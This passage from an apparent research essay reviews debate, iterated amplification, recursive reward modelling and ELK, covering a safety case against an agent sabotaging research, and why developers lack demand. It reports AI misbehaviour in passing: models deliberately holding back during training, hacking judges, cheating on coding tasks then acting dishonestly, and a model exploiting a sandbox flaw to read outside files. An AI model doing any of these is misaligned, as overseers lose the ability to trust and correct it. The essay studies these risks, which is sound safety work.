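They recommend building tests that imitate the difficulties of the intended use, such as having very few examples of the behaviour that a monitor should catch. This helps, but researchers can only imitate difficulties they have thought of. The tests also don't cover a model that deliberately interferes with attempts to find out what it knows.

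So tests on tasks with checkable answers are better at ruling methods out than at approving them. If a probe follows political leaning rather than truth on questions people can check, it will very likely do so on other questions too. But a probe that passes these tests might still fail on questions beyond human knowledge. A shortage of tasks can therefore explain why faults took so long to find, but more tasks alone would not have given a developer good grounds to rely on these methods.

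### Which proposals the shortage affected

The lack of tasks probably mattered most for debate. Once QuALITY, a set of reading questions, was available, at least eight projects used it to study debate or closely related kinds of oversight, even though everyone knew that hiding the story from the judge was artificial. Researchers with many good alternatives probably would not have kept returning to it. Two separate teams also had trouble with datasets in 2026, which suggests that good tasks were still scarce. But both teams found something usable, so the shortage seems to have slowed the work and shifted it towards mathematics rather than stopped it.

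A lack of test tasks is a weaker explanation for iterated amplification. Ought clearly lost time to the choice of tasks, and a good task would have made its failures easier to interpret. But sandwiching has been available since 2021, and Bowman and colleagues named amplification among the methods it suits. Nobody has since followed the 2018 algorithm with a human overseer on a sandwiching task, which suggests that something else was holding it back.

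The lack of test tasks hardly affected recursive reward modelling, because OpenAI's researchers could plant flaws and use them as ground truth. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but they were good enough to train a useful critic. A group with enough money and raters could often create the tasks it needed.

ARC chose not to run experiments on ELK in 2021, so a missing dataset didn't delay its own work. The quirky models and the Python vaults let others make new measurements soon after their release. But ELK in its full form is about facts that a model has learned and no person can check, so no dataset can contain labels for them.

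## Were the methods ready, and did developers need them?

Nobody ran the 2018 amplification algorithm with a human overseer even after suitable test tasks existed, so a shortage of tasks can't explain why. The methods may have been immature in several ways. The theory may have had known holes, the models of the day may have been too weak for the roles it gave them, or the methods may have worked but required more resources than the benefits to a developer justified. Whether a method is worth using depends on the alternatives, and developers had good ones for most of this period.

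### What debate still needs

Buhl and colleagues wrote their 2025 safety case sketch mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI company whose agent does AI research and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

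The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

The first step needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, so if a debater knows a strong counterargument but never uses it, training can't teach it to. A guarantee would be evidence that the model isn't passing up high rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing near its best.

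Nobody has such a guarantee yet, though *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to hold back during training can do so, and that monitors can detect simple forms of this. The DeepMind debate runs also show that a plateau is hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the generator and critic against each other, and both seemed to stop improving before the halfway point of training. But a critic trained on the true answers learned to classify solutions well, so the model had ability that debate training had not drawn out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises early debate theory for assuming an AI that can already solve the problem, and argues that the theory should focus on learning.

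Researchers have made the most progress on obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished. Three of its co-authors later repaired its main theorem, and in October 2026 they and Brown-Cohen proposed a simpler game. In this game, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into subclaims. Bob either picks one to dispute or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

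Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies of a drug are sound and find that it works, but the true share is no more than half. At least a sixth of all the studies must then be ones she has misjudged. If Bob picks one of her favourable studies at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. If Alice instead relies on 50 favourable studies out of 99, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and he can win by pointing this out.

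Honest play is now the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. But Bob's chance of reaching a false statement shrinks with every level of the argument. With five levels like the one above, it could be as low as 1 in 1,024, so it would take about a thousand debates to give him a 63% chance of exposing one false claim. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box. The new game also handles only the problems that prover-estimator debate already handled. Irving, who co-wrote both the 2025 protocol and the safety case sketch, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

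Human input has improved less. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Buhl and colleagues expected this problem to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people were right only 57.6% of the time after a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much of a debate a judge has to inspect, and suggests that very few human judgements may be enough even for complex tasks. This would reduce the amount of human input needed but not make it more accurate. Kenton and colleagues instead have people write the rules of the debate and audit the results while a model judges. The model's biases then matter most, and their critic soon found one, a preference for long critiques.

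The last requirement is a setting in which single errors are tolerable. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, the expected number of bad actions is ten. If sabotaging a project would take 50 bad actions, the company is probably safe. But an average of 1% across runs could also mean that every action is bad in one run out of a hundred, so the 1% limit has to hold within each run.

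Meeting this isolation requirement depends more on how companies use their models than on progress in debate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, and a disconnected datacentre is a stronger barrier than a software sandbox. Still, the safety case assumes a level of isolation that would make an agent much less convenient to use.

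### When models could play their parts

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, the year before GPT-2. The proposals required models to perform tasks they could not yet do, and some of these tasks are still difficult for them.

| Role | Proposal | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Helper that answers or splits sub-questions | Iterated amplification, 2018 | In 2019, GPT-2 split estimation questions the way a person did 15% of the time; in 2022, Stuhlmüller thought models barely good enough to replace crowd workers |
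| Critic that helps a rater | Recursive reward modelling, 2018 | In 2022, raters found about 50% more flaws with critiques from models; by late 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking all its code changes |
| Debater in a long exchange | Debate, 2018 | In 2023, GPT-4 rarely responded to its opponent's arguments; in 2026, single critiques were useful in training |
| Model with knowledge that its overseers lack | ELK, 2021 | In 2026, experiments still tested knowledge that people have |

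This order supports the argument from model strength, because criticising a finished answer is the least demanding of these roles and was the first to reach production. In the same interview, Irving said that models arguing back and forth lose accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can exchange dozens of points over several hours. He gave no measurements, and newer models may stay accurate for longer.

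Weak models explain the lack of progress before about 2022 better than the lack of progress since. In 2024, model debaters were already helping judges answer questions more accurately about a text the judges couldn't see, but the DeepMind training runs came out two years later. Weak models also can't explain the problems that appeared when people played the roles. The physics debates that revealed obfuscated arguments involved no models, so stronger models would not have removed that fault in the theory.

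### What debate costs a developer

Kenton and colleagues report that debate takes more training steps to reach its peak accuracy, partly because they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and because only about half of each batch trains the generator. If learning were proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch, the generator would need eight times as many steps. This is only a rough estimate, since training rarely scales so simply.

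The generator and critic also share one set of weights, so what the model learns in one role may interfere with the other. Giving each role its own weights would avoid this but double the memory needed. Debate also makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder. A developer would have to find rules, such as word limits, that stop the critic from dominating.

Debate slightly raised peak accuracy and, more usefully, kept accuracy near its peak. But a developer could also pay experts to grade 400 answers at each of several checkpoints in training, which would measure accuracy with a standard error of about two points. The developer could then notice a large fall and return to an earlier checkpoint, without training a critic. This alternative becomes less practical as answers get longer and harder for experts to grade, which is the situation debate is meant for.

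Irving thinks that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. He suggested that during a temporary pause in AI development, developers might accept a method that is 2 to 10 times slower, but that they would find this hard while racing each other.

### Why RLHF and RLVR were enough

RLHF and RLVR gave developers most of what they wanted with fewer resources. Jang and colleagues describe RLHF and RLAIF as established ways to shape a model's behaviour, and RLVR as the method for training reasoning models. Li and colleagues say that rewards a program can check are one of the main drivers of recent progress. Running a test or checking a formal proof takes little compute, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is.

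In the DeepMind experiment, training on the true answers also worked better than debate. A developer who already had those answers would have spent more on debate and got a worse result. That is a good commercial reason to ignore debate on tasks with known answers, even if the method works.

Developers can also increase the number of tasks on which ordinary training works. Irving expects them to do this by buying data, learning from how people use their models, and building new training environments. He has no inside knowledge, but he believes companies have also trained models against their own critiques since OpenAI's o1. According to Elasky and colleagues, when answers are hard to verify, developers rely substantially on expert labels and ratings from language models. These methods may eventually fail on harder tasks, but developers have little reason to switch to debate until then.

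Some developers may also have expected good behaviour to carry over to tasks they couldn't check. Irving recalls discussing this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and iterated amplification and now runs Anthropic. By Irving's account, Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well after it was scaled up. If that is right, overseers don't have to judge every difficult answer correctly.

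Irving is more doubtful, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Sparrow was much weaker than current models, so this is only limited evidence of how well they would generalise.

### Why demand may be rising

RLHF and RLVR work less well as models take on longer and fuzzier tasks, so Kenton and colleagues expect developers to rely more and more on models as judges.

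In every setup they tried without a critic, the model being trained learned to hack the judge. They suspect the same would happen with enough training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Irving makes a similar point about Go. A program trained against only one weak opponent learns bad habits that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player.

The harm may also spread to other tasks. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks later acted dishonestly and harmfully in unrelated situations. Kenton and colleagues see preventing this as the main reason to use debate. They would apply it to fuzzy tasks in general, rather than only to special training data about honesty.

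This is a strong case for better judging, but a weaker one for debate in particular. Most of these researchers work on debate, so they may be more optimistic about it than others. Kenton and colleagues tested two other ways to protect the judge, and neither worked. They think debate is more likely than updating the reward model during training to keep working as models improve, but they did not compare the two. A developer would probably want that comparison before taking on the extra work of adding a second player.

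### What developers said in 2026

Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mixture of character training, some form of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring. Character training tries to give a model generally good dispositions. Irving uses "scalable oversight" to mean that models help supervise their own training, with or without debate.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card says that post-training aimed to make the model's behaviour match the values in its constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and that crowd workers help by choosing between outputs and testing the models. None of its headings mentions debate, iterated amplification or ELK. The closest is a section on analysing the models' internals. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use these methods, because only about one of the card's more than 200 pages covers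 training, but it fits with Bodkin and colleagues' finding that there is no documented case of such use.

Google DeepMind has come closest to adopting debate, but Kenton and colleagues present their runs there as research and don't report using debate to train a released model. Li and colleagues describe DeepSeek's training of its mathematics model as "debate-like", but DeepSeek rewarded its critic for accuracy, whereas debate rewards a critic for winning.

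Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where a method like debate could be useful to a developer. Its chapter on misalignment argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic claims only that the current models' training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The safety case sketch aims to show something stronger, that training rewards honesty and has reached the point where honesty is the model's best strategy.
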